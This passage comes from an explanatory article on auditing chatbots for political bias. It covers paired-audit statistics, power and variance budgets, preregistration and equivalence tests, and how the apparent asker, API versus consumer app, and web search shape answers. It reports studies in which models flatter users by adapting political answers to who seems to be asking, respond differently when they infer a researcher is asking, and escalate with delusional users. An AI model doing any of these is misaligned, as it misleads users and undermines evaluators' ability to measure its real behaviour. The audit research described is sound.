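Vasilyev found two more changes, both in Claude. Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days it gave August. On those days its comments were about 16 percent longer and it gave a score of zero about twice as often. Opus 5 was more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At the highest effort setting, zeros rose from 2.5 percent of its scores to 14 percent, then became rare again on the day of the release, and Vasilyev does not know why.

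An ordinary user would have noticed little or none of this. But an auditor who asked about all the Democratic senators during Opus 5's neutral days, and about the Republicans a week later, could have mistaken the change for party bias. To prevent this, the auditor should send the two requests in each pair within minutes of each other, in random order, and spread the repeats over several days. Asking the same few questions every day can also help show when the service changes.

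### What the presidents' scores can't show

Vasilyev reports these averages for the four administrations, across all five set-ups:

| Administration | Actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 10 | +2.65 |
| Trump, first term | 9 | −0.67 |
| Biden | 9 | +2.04 |
| Trump, second term | 12 | −2.95 |

This pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. All five set-ups ranked the administrations in the same order, and a pair of set-ups gave the same action opposite signs only about 4 percent of the time.

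The scores still don't show that the chatbots treated the presidents differently, because the presidents did different things. Obama's list includes the Affordable Care Act and limits on emissions from coal plants. The list for Trump's second term includes pardons for people convicted over the January 6 attack and the closure of the US foreign aid agency. The study has no standard for what a fair chatbot would have given, so it can't show whether the scores are too harsh or too generous. Vasilyev measured how stable the judgments were and did not examine the reasons for them.

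The prompt may also have influenced the scores. It described the emissions limits as "credited with thousands of avoided deaths each year", while its description of Trump's pandemic response began with "Downplaying of the virus". It named the administration for each action, and Vasilyev did not test whether removing the name would change the scores. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, also helped choose the actions.

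An auditor could get closer to a paired test by using similar actions from the same list. In 2020 Trump signed a pandemic relief law worth $2.2 trillion, and in 2021 Biden signed one worth $1.9 trillion. The auditor could describe both in the same neutral form and run the prompt with and without the presidents' names, but that would still be only one pair. Vasilyev's 12,000 scores have a similar limit because they cover just 40 actions. Collecting 300 scores for each action makes its average very precise but doesn't widen the sample of actions.

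### Counting refusals

Suppose a chatbot either writes a speech or refuses. For each pair of requests, it can grant both, refuse both, or grant one and refuse the other. A pair with one refusal and one speech is a discordant pair. McNemar's test, the standard way to compare matched yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the discordant pairs, because the others don't show which politician got better treatment. If party makes no difference, discordant pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test measures how far they depart from an even split:

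z = (R − D) / √(R + D)

R is the number of pairs in which the chatbot refuses only the request about the Republican, and D is the number in which it refuses only the one about the Democrat. If party makes no difference, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 percent of the time.

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 pairs of answers, and the chatbot refuses only the Republican request in 60 pairs and only the Democratic one in 30. The gap is 3 percentage points and z is 30 / √90 = 3.16, which is strong evidence of a difference. With counts of 165 and 135, the gap would still be 3 points, but z would be 30 / √300 = 1.73. The same gap is harder to detect when there are more discordant pairs (those with exactly one refusal), because heads and tails are more likely to differ by at least 30 in 300 fair coin tosses than in 90.

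The auditor can estimate the necessary number of pairs in advance. If p is the share of pairs that are discordant and d is the gap, then

pairs needed = [1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²)]² / d²

The number of pairs needed depends on how many are discordant, meaning that the two answers are scored differently. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point gap (z = 0.84), with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm (z = 1.96), an auditor needs about 783 independent pairs of answers if 9 percent are discordant and about 2,614 if 30 percent are.

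But researchers seldom know the share of discordant pairs before they start, as Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson point out in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (2016). In a chapter of *Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018), they describe a hiring audit in which 300 employers each received two applicants, one with an arrest record. Thirteen percent of employers called back only the applicant without the record, and 9 percent called back only the one with it. This 4-point gap gives a z of only 1.48. By the formula above, the audit would have needed nearly 1,080 employers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that size.

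The chapter also estimates that an audit needs 603 pairs to detect a 5-point gap with 90 percent power if 85 percent of the pairs agree, and 1,035 if 75 percent agree. These figures come from a slightly different approximation. If fewer than half the pairs agree, sending each employer only one applicant and comparing the two groups takes fewer tests. Current chatbots grant most requests, so most pairs will agree and pairing is a good choice.

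When refusals are rare, the auditor may have only a handful of discordant pairs. Many textbooks recommend an "exact" version of McNemar's test for small samples, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious. With seven discordant pairs in one direction and one in the other, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, while a corrected version called the mid-p test gives 0.039. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if there is no real difference. In the 9,595 situations for which the researchers calculated exact error rates, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent. The ordinary z test's rate sometimes did, reaching at most 5.4 percent.

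Unequal treatment that runs in both directions can also cancel out in a total. If a chatbot refuses speeches only for the Republican in half the senator pairs and only for the Democrat in the other half, the overall gap is zero. *PowerBench* therefore calculates an unsigned bias, which can't cancel out, as well as a signed one. An auditor of politicians can do the same, but chance alone will make the unsigned figure greater than zero, so the auditor has to compare it with the unsigned figure for same-party pairs.

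The calculations above are for independent pairs of answers. The senator audit produces 3,000 cross-party pairs of answers (30 pairs of senators × 20 templates × 5 repeats), which looks like more than enough. But a chatbot that refuses to write a cruel joke about a senator once will probably refuse the next time too, so the second refusal adds little information. A rough correction is to divide the number of pairs of answers by

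1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pairs of answers for each pair of senators, and ρ is the correlation among those pairs of answers. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 3,000 pairs of answers give about as much information as 504 independent pairs. That is too few to detect a 3-point gap reliably, even if only 9 percent of the pairs of answers are discordant.

### Spending a budget on scores

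For scores, the auditor has to decide how to divide the budget between pairs of politicians, templates and repeats. The variance of the average gap, which is the square of its standard error, is

variance = σF²/F + σT²/T + σFT²/(FT) + 2σe²/(FTR)

F is the number of pairs of figures, T the number of templates and R the number of repeats. Each σ is a standard deviation:

- σF measures how much the gap varies from one pair of politicians to another.
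- σT measures how much it varies from one template to another.
- σFT covers particular combinations, such as a joke template that brings up one senator's scandal.
- σe is the random variation between repeats. It counts twice because each gap involves two answers.

Only the last term contains R, so repeats reduce only the last term. Suppose that on a five-point scale for warmth, the four standard deviations are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. For the senator audit, the variance is

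0.09/30 + 0.04/20 + 0.16/600 + 0.50/3,000 = 0.0030 + 0.0020 + 0.0003 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.0054

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.074. With 80 percent power and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the audit can detect a gap of 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.21 points. The table compares other ways to design the cross-party part of the audit.

| Pairs | Templates | Repeats | Answers | Smallest gap it can reliably detect |
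|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 20 | 5 | 6,000 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 60,000 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 50 | 2 | 6,000 | 0.18 |
| 120 | 20 | 5 | 24,000 | 0.15 |
| 120 | 80 | 1 | 19,200 | 0.10 |

Going from five repeats to 50 requires ten times as many answers and barely improves the audit. Using the same 6,000 answers for 50 templates with two repeats each is better. Adding pairs helps more, but the Senate has only 100 members, so an auditor who wants 120 pairs has to include other politicians, such as House members or governors, and match them within each office.

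More templates can't fully make up for too few politicians. With 30 pairs, even an unlimited number of templates would leave the smallest detectable gap at about 0.15, and with 20 templates, an unlimited number of pairs would leave it at about 0.13. Psychologists have the same problem when they show a sample of words or pictures to a sample of people. *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects* cites a finding by Westfall and colleagues that adding participants eventually stops increasing a study's power unless the researchers also add items. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people and 40 items. That number doesn't apply to audits, since chatbot scores vary differently from reaction times, but a similar balance between pairs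 and templates is sensible.

The standard deviations in this example are invented, and an auditor has to estimate the real ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies everything the full study will vary. For the senator audit, this could mean eight pairs, eight templates and three repeats, or 384 answers. Eight pairs give only a rough estimate of σF, so the auditor should allow for a larger value when choosing the final design. Messing's more general version of the formula also has terms for the judge models, whose disagreements add error to the scores.

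### One pair is evidence about two people

If an audit has just one cross-party pair, the first term in the formula is 0.09/1, so the standard error can't fall below 0.3, however many templates and repeats the audit uses. The audit therefore can't reliably detect a party gap smaller than 0.84 points. A single pair also gives the auditor no way to estimate σF, so the auditor wouldn't know how large the standard error was.

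The same data can support a narrower claim, such as that the chatbot is warmer toward Senator A than toward Senator B. Differences between pairs of senators then don't matter, and an audit with 20 templates and five repeats could detect a gap of about 0.34. If the claim covers only those 20 templates, the remaining uncertainty comes from random variation between repeats, and the detectable gap falls to 0.20. Fifty repeats would reduce it to 0.06. Repeats are therefore very useful for showing that a chatbot treats two particular people differently on particular requests, but they add little to a claim about Democrats and Republicans.

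NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its 2026 report AI 800-3, between a model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Researchers have to calculate the two differently. An auditor can likewise describe how a chatbot treats 60 particular senators more precisely than how it treats their parties.

Using many pairs makes the wider claim possible because ordinary differences between senators tend to cancel out, provided they don't systematically favor one party. An average gap of 0.25 over 30 well-matched pairs would be much harder to explain by anything other than party than the same gap in a single pair.

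An audit also needs enough same-party pairs to estimate how large ordinary gaps are. Suppose the gaps in the senator audit's 15 same-party pairs have a standard deviation of 0.30. The 95 percent confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from about 0.22 to 0.47. The auditor can tell roughly how large ordinary gaps are, but should be careful about calling any one cross-party gap unusual.

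### When repeats are worth the money

Other research has found repeats more useful. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of language models on the same questions and separated the variation due to chance from the variation due to the choice of questions. Chance was usually the larger source, so averaging several answers to each question made the comparisons much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions, comparing two models without pairing or averaging could detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Using both methods lowered that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

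This is consistent with the table of designs for the senator audit. Wang compared similar models that tend to find the same questions hard, so pairing left little variation except chance. In a political audit, the two people being compared may differ in many ways. But some templates are closer to Wang's case. When the chatbot corrects a press release supplied in the prompt, the gap should hardly depend on which senators are in the pair. Suppose σF and σT are only 0.05 for such templates, σFT is 0.1, and σe is still 0.5. With 30 pairs and 20 templates, the smallest detectable gap would fall from 0.09 with one repeat to 0.06 with five and 0.04 with 50.

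The gains still shrink as repeats increase. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with right-or-wrong answers to questions of evenly spread difficulty. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, collecting four reduces it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Messing found a similar pattern on a multiple-choice test. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as dividing the same budget based on a pilot study, which mostly meant asking more questions.

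Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove randomness, because this changes what the researcher is measuring. Suppose a chatbot normally writes a requested speech for one senator 60 percent of the time and for another 40 percent. If it always took the more likely option, it would write every speech for the first senator and none for the second, and the gap would grow from 20 points to 100. If the rates were 95 and 55 percent, it would write every speech for both, and a real gap of 40 points would disappear.

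### Allowing for related answers

The most common statistical mistake in these audits is to treat every answer as independent evidence. In the senator audit, using the same invented figures, an analyst who made this mistake would divide the standard deviation of all 3,000 gaps between individual answers by √3,000 and get a standard error of about 0.016 instead of 0.074. An average gap of 0.05 would then look like strong evidence of bias (z = 3.1), although the correct z is only 0.7.

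Errors of this kind occur in real tests. In a reading test Miller examined, 9,622 questions were based on 588 passages, and allowing for the relation between questions about the same passage made the standard error three times larger. In Messing's analyses of safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small. Collecting more data can make the problem worse, because the reported margin of error keeps shrinking while the errors it leaves out stay the same.

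Messing also reanalyzed the rankings of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks. The published margins of error covered only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. With those margins, four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other could be told apart. When Messing added the variation due to tasks and software set-ups, none of the pairs could be told apart.

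One remedy is to recalculate the result many times, each time drawing a new sample of whole groups from the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions, so each new sample includes all of a question's paraphrases or none of them. An auditor can do the same with pairs of senators, keeping all 100 gaps for each pair together.

But resampling only the pairs leaves out the variation between templates. In the senator audit, it would give a standard error of about 0.059, still too small for a claim about requests in general. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* describes a better method, a mixed-effects model that treats both people and test items as samples. The paper's warning also applies to audits of politicians. An analysis that treats only the people as a sample may reach conclusions that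 hold only for the particular items used, and vice versa.

### Many tests and one plan

An auditor who tests each of the 20 templates separately will probably find a statistically significant difference in at least one, even if the chatbot treats both parties the same. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each test, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, if the tests are independent. Testing several scores and several chatbots raises that chance further.

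Two common corrections limit false claims when an audit makes many comparisons. Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false claim. With 20 comparisons, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes.

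Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the other 16 are above 0.05. Only the first result is significant under Holm's method, while the first three are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm's method is better when the auditor plans to accuse a company of bias on a particular template. Benjamini-Hochberg is more useful for finding templates to examine further. Either method works only if the auditor includes every test. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to all the comparisons between models, not just the ones a user might want to report.

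The auditor should also publish a plan before collecting any answers, which is called preregistration. The plan should list the pairs, the templates, the scoring instructions, the dates of collection and how the auditor will handle refusals. It should name one main result, such as the average cross-party gap in warmth over all templates, because testing 20 results makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. It should also fix the number of answers. An auditor who checks the results every evening and stops as soon as a gap becomes significant will get false alarms far more than 5 percent of the time.

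These choices can decide the result. Messing cites a study by Baumann and colleagues that used language models to label texts and repeated the analysis with different models and prompts. With current top models, 31 percent of the hypotheses tested led to wrong conclusions. Someone who picked the most convenient set-up could reverse the direction of 68 percent of the statistically significant effects. In a political audit, people on both sides have a reason to do that, and a published plan lets readers check whether the auditor did.

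An auditor who preregisters a plan can still investigate surprises. If the chatbot unexpectedly refuses to write retirement speeches for Republicans, the auditor should report the refusals, say that the plan didn't cover them, and test for them again with new senators and wording.

### When the audit finds no gap

An audit that is too small can miss a real difference in how the chatbot treats the parties, so finding no significant gap doesn't show equal treatment. To claim equal treatment, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any gap large enough to matter.

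The auditor first chooses a margin, such as 0.10 points on the warmth scale, and includes it in the plan. The auditor then calculates the 90 percent confidence interval for the average gap, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. A 90 percent interval corresponds to two tests at the 5 percent level, one for each direction. If the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10, the auditor can say that any average gap is probably smaller than the margin.

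The chatbot could not have passed this test in the senator audit. The standard error is 0.074, so even if the measured gap were zero, the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.12. The audit found no clear gap but could not rule out one of 0.10. With 120 pairs, 80 templates and one repeat, the standard error would be 0.036, and the chatbot would pass if the measured gap were no larger than 0.04.

The margin is a matter of judgment, and a company testing its own product has a reason to choose a wide one. The auditor could base it on what people notice, for example by asking raters from both parties to compare speeches and finding the smallest difference in warmth that most of them detect. A finding of equivalence applies only to the average across requests. A chatbot could pass while being 0.5 points warmer toward Democrats in speeches and 0.5 points warmer toward Republicans in jokes, so the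 report should also give the gap for each kind of request.

An audit can also find no gap because its scoring is poor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method that guards against this with two checks. One compares two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The other introduces a known difference to see whether the test detects it. For the senator audit, the auditor could secretly instruct a copy of the chatbot to be slightly cooler toward Republicans and score its answers the same way. If the audit missed that difference, finding no gap in the real chatbot would be very weak evidence that none exists.

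## Who appears to be asking, and through which product

A published plan limits how far an auditor's expectations can shape the analysis, but expectations can also affect the answers. Heckman and Siegelman raised this problem about hiring audits run by the Urban Institute, a US research organization. Neumark recounts that the testers knew the study's purpose and learned in training about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". They might have unintentionally produced the expected result in interviews, for example by showing less confidence. Written applications avoid this problem because their text stays the same whatever the sender expects.

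Like a résumé, a prompt is written, so an auditor's manner can't affect the response, but its wording can still suggest who wrote it. An employer has little reason to suspect that a résumé comes from a researcher, whereas few people except researchers send a chatbot hundreds of multiple-choice questions about politics. If the model adjusts its answers to whoever seems to be asking, an audit partly measures how the model responds to auditors.

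### How far answers follow the asker

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether who appears to be asking affects a model's political answers. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They collected 30,990 responses to political questionnaires from six models by five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main comparison, they used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans had disagreed most, and checked whether each model's answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. They then added one sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

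| Stated asker | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across the six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The researchers also measured the distance between each answer and the answers of each party's respondents. On average, the conservative label moved the models 0.081 closer to Republicans, and the progressive label moved them 0.010 closer to Democrats. The rightward shift was about eight times as large, though the exact multiple means little because the leftward shift was so close to zero. When the researchers averaged four rounds of answers instead of using one, the leftward shift disappeared, while the effect of the conservative label hardly changed. The asymmetry is better supported than its exact size, since all six models showed it.

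One explanation is that the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. Törnberg and Schimmel had the models predict which answer the asker wanted before answering each of the 30 most partisan questions. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models predicted the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and the Republican one 11 percent. The Democratic share rose to 87 percent for the progressive asker and fell to 19 percent for the conservative one. In a separate test, 94 percent of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

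These reports are weaker evidence than the shifts in the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not match what produced its answer. A model that leans left might also name its own preferred answer as the one the asker wants. On average, the models rated the unidentified asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

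### The ceiling argument

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the asymmetry to a ceiling effect. Before anyone mentioned party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' about three quarters of the time, so they had much more room to move right than left. As a ceiling would predict, the models that started furthest to the left moved least for the progressive asker and most for the conservative one, with a correlation of 0.80 between a model's initial lean and its rightward shift. This counts against the rival explanation they consider, that training has made models resist conservative cues, because the models furthest to the left should then have moved least for the conservative asker.

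With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The correlation could also be simple arithmetic, because if the conservative label brought every model to roughly the same place for any reason, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest. That could happen if the models read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift but argue that it doesn't explain all of it. Their best evidence may be a milder version in which the asker claimed to work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or its progressive counterpart, the Center for American Progress. Those introductions don't prompt the model to play a role, yet they produced a weaker version of the same asymmetry.

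The ceiling also can't show where the initial lean comes from. A model that leans left for every asker, and adjusts equally to please users on both sides, would hit the same ceiling as one that leans left only because it assumes the asker is progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would vanish with a neutral prompt, and their data suggest much of it would remain. When the asker was "an ordinary American", a student with civics homework, or a retiree with a mailed survey, the answers moved by no more than 0.035 on average, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same 30 questions.

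Few people state their party in the first sentence, but models can also infer a user's politics over the course of a conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, simulated users revealed their views over seven messages before asking the test question. The researchers ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and political identity, 7,500 in all. On the three topics with five levels of political identity, every system then placed the users in the correct order from conservative to liberal.

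### When an asker effect cancels within a pair

These studies asked about issues, so they don't show whether a chatbot treats politicians differently. A paired audit is partly protected from the effects of who appears to be asking, because anything the chatbot does for one kind of asker regardless of the politician cancels out when the answers about the two politicians are compared. But if the chatbot favors politicians from the asker's own party, that will still affect the difference between the answers.

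Let g be the gap for an asker whose politics are unknown, calculated as the Democratic senator's score minus the Republican's. Let m(D) be the extra warmth toward Democrats when a Democrat asks, and m(R) the extra warmth toward Republicans when a Republican asks. Then

gap for a Democratic asker = g + m(D)

gap for a Republican asker = g − m(R)

The table gives invented warmth scores for two chatbots. Both chatbots are 0.10 points cooler toward Republican askers, whichever senator they ask about. The second is also 0.15 points warmer when the senator belongs to the asker's party.

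| Chatbot and asker | Democratic senator | Republican senator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot, Democratic asker | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| First chatbot, Republican asker | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Second chatbot, Democratic asker | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Second chatbot, Republican asker | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The first chatbot gives Republican users worse service, but this doesn't affect an audit of how it treats politicians. With the second chatbot, an auditor would find a strong preference for Democrats by testing only Democratic askers, and a preference for Republicans by testing only Republican askers. Leaving out the asker's party doesn't solve the problem if the model assumes one. If it treated every unidentified asker as a Democrat, the measured gap would be 0.20, four times g.

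Testing both askers lets the auditor separate the two effects. The average of 0.20 and −0.10 is 0.05, which is g, and half their difference is 0.15, which is the bonus. This works only when the bonus is the same size for both askers, and the results on issues suggest that it may not be. If m(D) were 0.02 and m(R) were 0.16, the gaps would be 0.07 and −0.11. Their average of −0.02 would suggest a slight preference for Republicans, although g is still 0.05. The auditor should therefore publish the gap for each asker as well as the average.

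In a same-party pair, either both senators get the bonus or neither does, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The same is true of a judge's preference for one party. A small gap in same-party pairs therefore isn't evidence that the apparent asker had no effect.

Some templates also suggest the asker's party without stating it. Someone who wants a speech in praise of a Republican senator is probably a Republican, so swapping in a Democrat's name changes the apparent asker as well as the politician. For the second chatbot, the auditor would then be comparing 0.70 (a Democrat asking about a Democrat) with 0.55 (a Republican asking about a Republican). The gap would be 0.15, because the chatbot's less favorable treatment of Republican askers no longer cancels out. A request for insults suggests that the asker dislikes the senator's party, so the auditor would be comparing 0.45 (a Republican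 asking about a Democrat) with 0.50 (a Democrat asking about a Republican), a gap of −0.05. The chatbot would seem to favor Democrats in speeches and Republicans in insults, although it applied the same rule to both.

Auditors can fix this by stating the asker's party in every version of the prompt, in the same words whichever politician it names. "I'm a registered Republican who writes speeches for a living" makes a request to praise a Democrat believable, and is harder for the chatbot to mistake for an instruction to write as a Republican would.

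### An audit in real users' accounts

A stated party affiliation is a crude substitute for a real user's account, which may contain months of earlier conversations. Imitating such an account is difficult. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers tried to give two ChatGPT accounts opposing political views through the memory feature. At first ChatGPT stored nothing. One belief about abortion took eight prompts to save, while others were saved on the first try.

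The alternative is to recruit people who already have accounts. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a study in which volunteers pasted 13 questions into their own chatbots. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy automated this step in its study of ChatGPT before the midterms. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, it recruited 160 participants in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the questions through their accounts with memory on and off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants had told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

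Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of each answer on a scale from −3, the most favorable to Democrats, to +3, the most favorable to Republicans. The judges were not told which answers had used memory. Turning memory on moved the answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's side, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. If the shift was equal for both parties, memory moved the answers given to Democrats and Republicans 0.20 standard deviations further apart.

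The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Individual answers could change much more than the average did. For one Michigan Democrat, whose main concern was the protection of democracy, the judges scored the answer at 0 without memory but at −3 once ChatGPT could draw on past conversations.

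The Center calls this analysis preliminary and says the numbers may change. The analysis shows that memory affects answers, but not that ChatGPT was responding to the user's party. Someone who has often discussed a union job might get an answer that emphasizes labor policy, which could favor Democrats even if ChatGPT did not infer how that person votes. Turning memory off also does not hide everything about the user, since a model can often still see their full name and approximate location. Because the questions did not swap matched politicians, the result is evidence that the asker affects election answers, but it does not measure m(D) or m(R).

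The shift is tiny compared with the one Törnberg and Schimmel found, but the two studies measured different things. A multiple-choice question forces the model to take a position, whereas ChatGPT could answer the election questions by describing both sides. Törnberg and Schimmel also tested models through the developer API, which has no memory of a user's past conversations.

### The API and the product

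In Convovo's study, GPT nearly always chose Democrats and Grok usually chose Republicans when told to name one candidate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the prompt had explicitly demanded a recommendation and that "the API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". The spokesperson also said that ChatGPT declines to tell users whom to vote for.

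The reply is right about outright recommendations. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to answer Convovo's question, and the Princeton results confirm that ChatGPT seldom recommends a candidate. But a chatbot can refuse to name a candidate and still describe one more favorably. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the study, later used simple prompts to get both consumer apps to choose, and their choices largely matched the API results. His test was informal, but it suggests that the preference remained in the apps despite their refusals.

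*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of the API and the website. The researchers sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both, five times each. The prompts came from nine standard tests, including ones for social bias and sycophancy. The researchers turned memory off, used a new browser session for every question, and submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other. API answers were correct 3.4 percentage points more often on average and slightly more consistent between repeats.

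The difference between the API and the website varied widely across models and tests. A uniform drop of 3.4 points would matter little to a paired audit, because it would lower both politicians' scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. But on the sycophancy test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API. On the social bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 percent to 91.5) but lower on the website (90.8 to 93.9). None of the tests compared politicians, so these results don't show whether the route would affect one party's senators more than the other's, but they make it unsafe to assume that it wouldn't.

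An auditor also cannot use a formula to correct for the difference between API and website results, because the difference varies by model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations with simulated users who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behavior through the API as on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5 showed more of this behavior on the website, but the difference was smaller.

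This may be partly because a consumer product adds standing instructions, filters and tools to the model. But when Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests, the average size of the difference between the two routes fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. The website and the API may also run different versions of a model. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of chatbots' answers about mental health, found that none of the developers it examined disclosed which version served users who had not logged in.

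The API still has the large advantage of giving the auditor more control over each step, which makes it the better place to look for the cause of a gap. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) explains this with apartment recommendations. If a consumer product doesn't mention a cheap apartment, the auditor can't tell whether the search failed to find it or the model left it out. The same problem arises when the product doesn't mention a senator's best-known bill. However, an auditor who wants to make a claim about what voters are told needs to test the product that voters use.

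### Web search as a cause outside the model

With web search on, a chatbot's answer depends on what other people have published that week, including people who publish to influence chatbots. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots on topics recently covered by 12 partisan sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, that pose as independent local news. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from the analysts' article in Politico. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2 percent of 168 answers, ranging from 70.8 percent for ChatGPT to 29.2 percent for Grok. Only one answer mentioned that a cited site was partisan.

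The chatbots cited the left-leaning sites in 36.3 percent of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. The analysts suggest that this difference may have more to do with the left-leaning sites posting far more often than with the models. A model that picked relevant articles without regard to party would still cite the side that posted more often, and an auditor who saw only the answers might blame the model for the difference.

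The figures don't show how often ordinary users see such citations, because NewsGuard chose its questions to match the sites' coverage. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the gap between ChatGPT and the next two chatbots, Copilot and Perplexity, is just four answers (17 against 13). NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

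An NPR test showed how sites posing as local news can affect how a chatbot treats a candidate. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. ChatGPT cited sites from the same network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

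Other sites push in the opposite direction. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests of the Ballot Brief, an AI-written election guide that one man controls. In those tests, Copilot cited the guide in 75 percent of its election answers and ChatGPT in 22 percent. Two chatbots could therefore treat the same candidates differently mainly because they found different websites.

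The model is still partly responsible for answers that rely on search, because it usually writes the search terms and chooses which results to use. In Convovo's study, GPT searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes ignored their Republican opponents entirely. In follow-up tests without search, Grok mostly refused to choose, but GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of 30 sampled races. GPT's preference therefore did not depend on search, though Grok's may have.

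A gap that comes from search is usually unwarranted, since a Democrat doesn't become a better candidate because supporters have set up more websites. But the gap isn't evidence of a preference in the model itself, and changes to the search system might reduce it without retraining.

### Crossing asker, product and search

The auditor can separate these causes by testing every combination of them. The senator audit would need three askers (no stated party, a Democrat and a Republican), two routes (the API and the consumer app) and two search settings (on and off), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. Each version requires 9,000 answers, so the full audit would require 108,000.

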